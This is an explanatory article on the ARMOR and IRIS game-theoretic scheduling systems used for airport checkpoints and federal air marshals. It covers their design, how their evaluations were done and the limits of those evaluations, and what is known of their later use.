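Officers can require a checkpoint, forbid one, or ask for at least one within a set of time slots. They might require one when the state governor is flying. If they forbid C, the software always chooses A and B. It warns them when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but leaves the decision to them.

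Occasional changes do little harm if the attacker cannot predict them. Forbidding C on a random tenth of days lowers its coverage from 0.30 to 0.27. But if C is forbidden every Friday, a patient attacker can learn when to use that road. ARMOR applies these restrictions after it has solved the game, so the plan does not account for the attacker's response to them. A regular restriction should be included in the game before the solver runs. Jain and colleagues reported that, in practice, officers had chosen not to alter the schedules.

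The officers objected to the first dog-patrol schedules, which specified their movements in too much detail. They preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events.

### IRIS and the air marshals

IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) had far more targets. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues used a week of real data on 2,571 flights between the United States and one foreign region. Entering four payoffs per flight would have required 10,284 numbers. They instead asked for values for flight attributes, such as the cities served and the areas flown over, and used a formula to combine these into payoffs. This took 114 entries, and adding flights with the same attributes would take no more. Users could still change the payoffs of a single flight.

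The model treats each flight as a target because an attacker chooses a flight, although treating each marshal's tour as one target would have been simpler. Suppose one tour contains two flights of medium value, and another with the same total value contains a very valuable flight and a nearly worthless one. A model with tours as targets would protect both tours equally. The attacker would then pick the very valuable flight, which should have had more protection.

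The region's flights formed 2,416 possible tours. ERASER-C solved every test game in under 15 minutes with 100, 200 or 500 marshals, which were hypothetical numbers because the real one is secret. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, reports that by 2012 IRIS had switched to ASPEN, which avoids the errors ERASER-C can make with longer tours.

After solving the game, IRIS drew a schedule that assigned marshals to tours. Schedulers could change assignments by hand, adjust the inputs and solve again, or draw another schedule from the same lottery. Redrawing until the result looks right changes the odds. For example, if schedulers reject any schedule that repeats yesterday's flights, an attacker can learn that yesterday's flights are safer to attack. Jain and colleagues reported that users rarely drew again.

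Tsai and colleagues spent months adapting the interface to the air marshals' existing practice. They also let the schedulers examine IRIS's output with their usual reporting tools, and found that this worked as well as trying to convince them the method was correct.

### What the evaluations measured

Most of the numerical evidence compares payoffs within the model. With data from Los Angeles airport, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams assigned uniformly at random gave −1.47. For IRIS's largest test region, a uniform schedule scored 19% lower than the optimised one, and a schedule weighted by the attacker's payoffs scored 9% lower.

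These comparisons show how much optimisation can matter if the model is right, but they do not test the model. An optimal plan cannot do worse than another feasible plan when both scores use the same payoffs and assumptions about the attacker. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale, so "19% worse" does not mean 19% more successful attacks.

Jain and colleagues also simulated the airport's earlier practice. Officers had rotated checkpoints with some random changes, and never used the same one two days running. The simulated attacker watched for patterns for up to 100 days. ARMOR's schedules gave the police a higher average payoff than either a fixed rotation or a random schedule without repeats. This comparison is more useful because a real observer could exploit a weakness in the old schedules.

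Pita and colleagues also published the share of checkpoints at each of five locations for the same shift in two weeks:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 33% | 5% | 33% | 0% | 29% |
| Week 2 | 19% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 19% |

An attacker who watched only the first week might have concluded that location 4 was always open. The schedules were therefore hard to predict from brief observation, but the table does not show whether anyone tried to predict them.

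Senior airport police officers said that ARMOR had made the airport safer, and the air marshals' own review of IRIS, the details of which are secret, led to its pilot use in October 2009. These expert judgements are good evidence that the software was practical and that its users trusted it, but weaker evidence that it stopped attacks.

The field data come from ARMOR's checkpoints, where police recorded four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. In January 2009 they found weapons seven times, including 16 handguns on one occasion. Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints also changed. Without the number of vehicles searched before ARMOR, nobody can tell whether each search became more productive. Drivers carrying drugs or a gun are also not necessarily attackers who have studied the checkpoints. If the schedules deterred people,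 the police might have found fewer weapons.

The researchers did not run a controlled trial, which would have meant alternating old and new schedules for months at a time while travel, crime and politics stayed the same. Attackers who respond to what they have seen over a long period might also behave differently during a trial than under a permanent schedule. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that even a long trial might record none under either method.

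Evidence about air marshals in general is also thin. In *Aviation Security* (2017), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) explore ways to measure deterrence, starting with air marshals. Officials had said that deterrence was "difficult to model, measure, and quantify" (Truthout, *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*). The TSA told GAO that from 2018 to 2021 it had studied how attackers change their plans in response to security measures, including air marshals. In July 2024, however, an inspector general found that the agency still had no baseline goals for judging the marshals' daily work (Government Executive, *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts*, 2024).

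### Whether the systems are still in use

ARMOR passed its six-month trial, and by April 2008 airport officials had agreed to adopt it more permanently, according to *Security from chaos* (2008). Tambe and colleagues still listed it as in use in 2012. No later public confirmation appears to exist, so its status in December 2026 is unknown.

The latest confirmation that IRIS was in use is from May 2016. According to GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), officials said they used it to randomise coverage of international flights. By then its role seems to have been narrower than the original design suggests. Officials first used intelligence reports to decide what share of flights to cover at each destination and selected specific flights, then ran the software to make the pattern unpredictable. Used this way, the software can hide the schedule from an attacker, but it cannot correct a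 poor division of marshals between destinations.

In March 2018 the air marshals changed their method to give priority to flights carrying passengers whom the TSA's screening rules had marked as higher risk. GAO reported that in November 2020 they were reviewing their strategy again. Neither the change nor the review shows whether IRIS remained part of the process, and its status in December 2026 is unknown.
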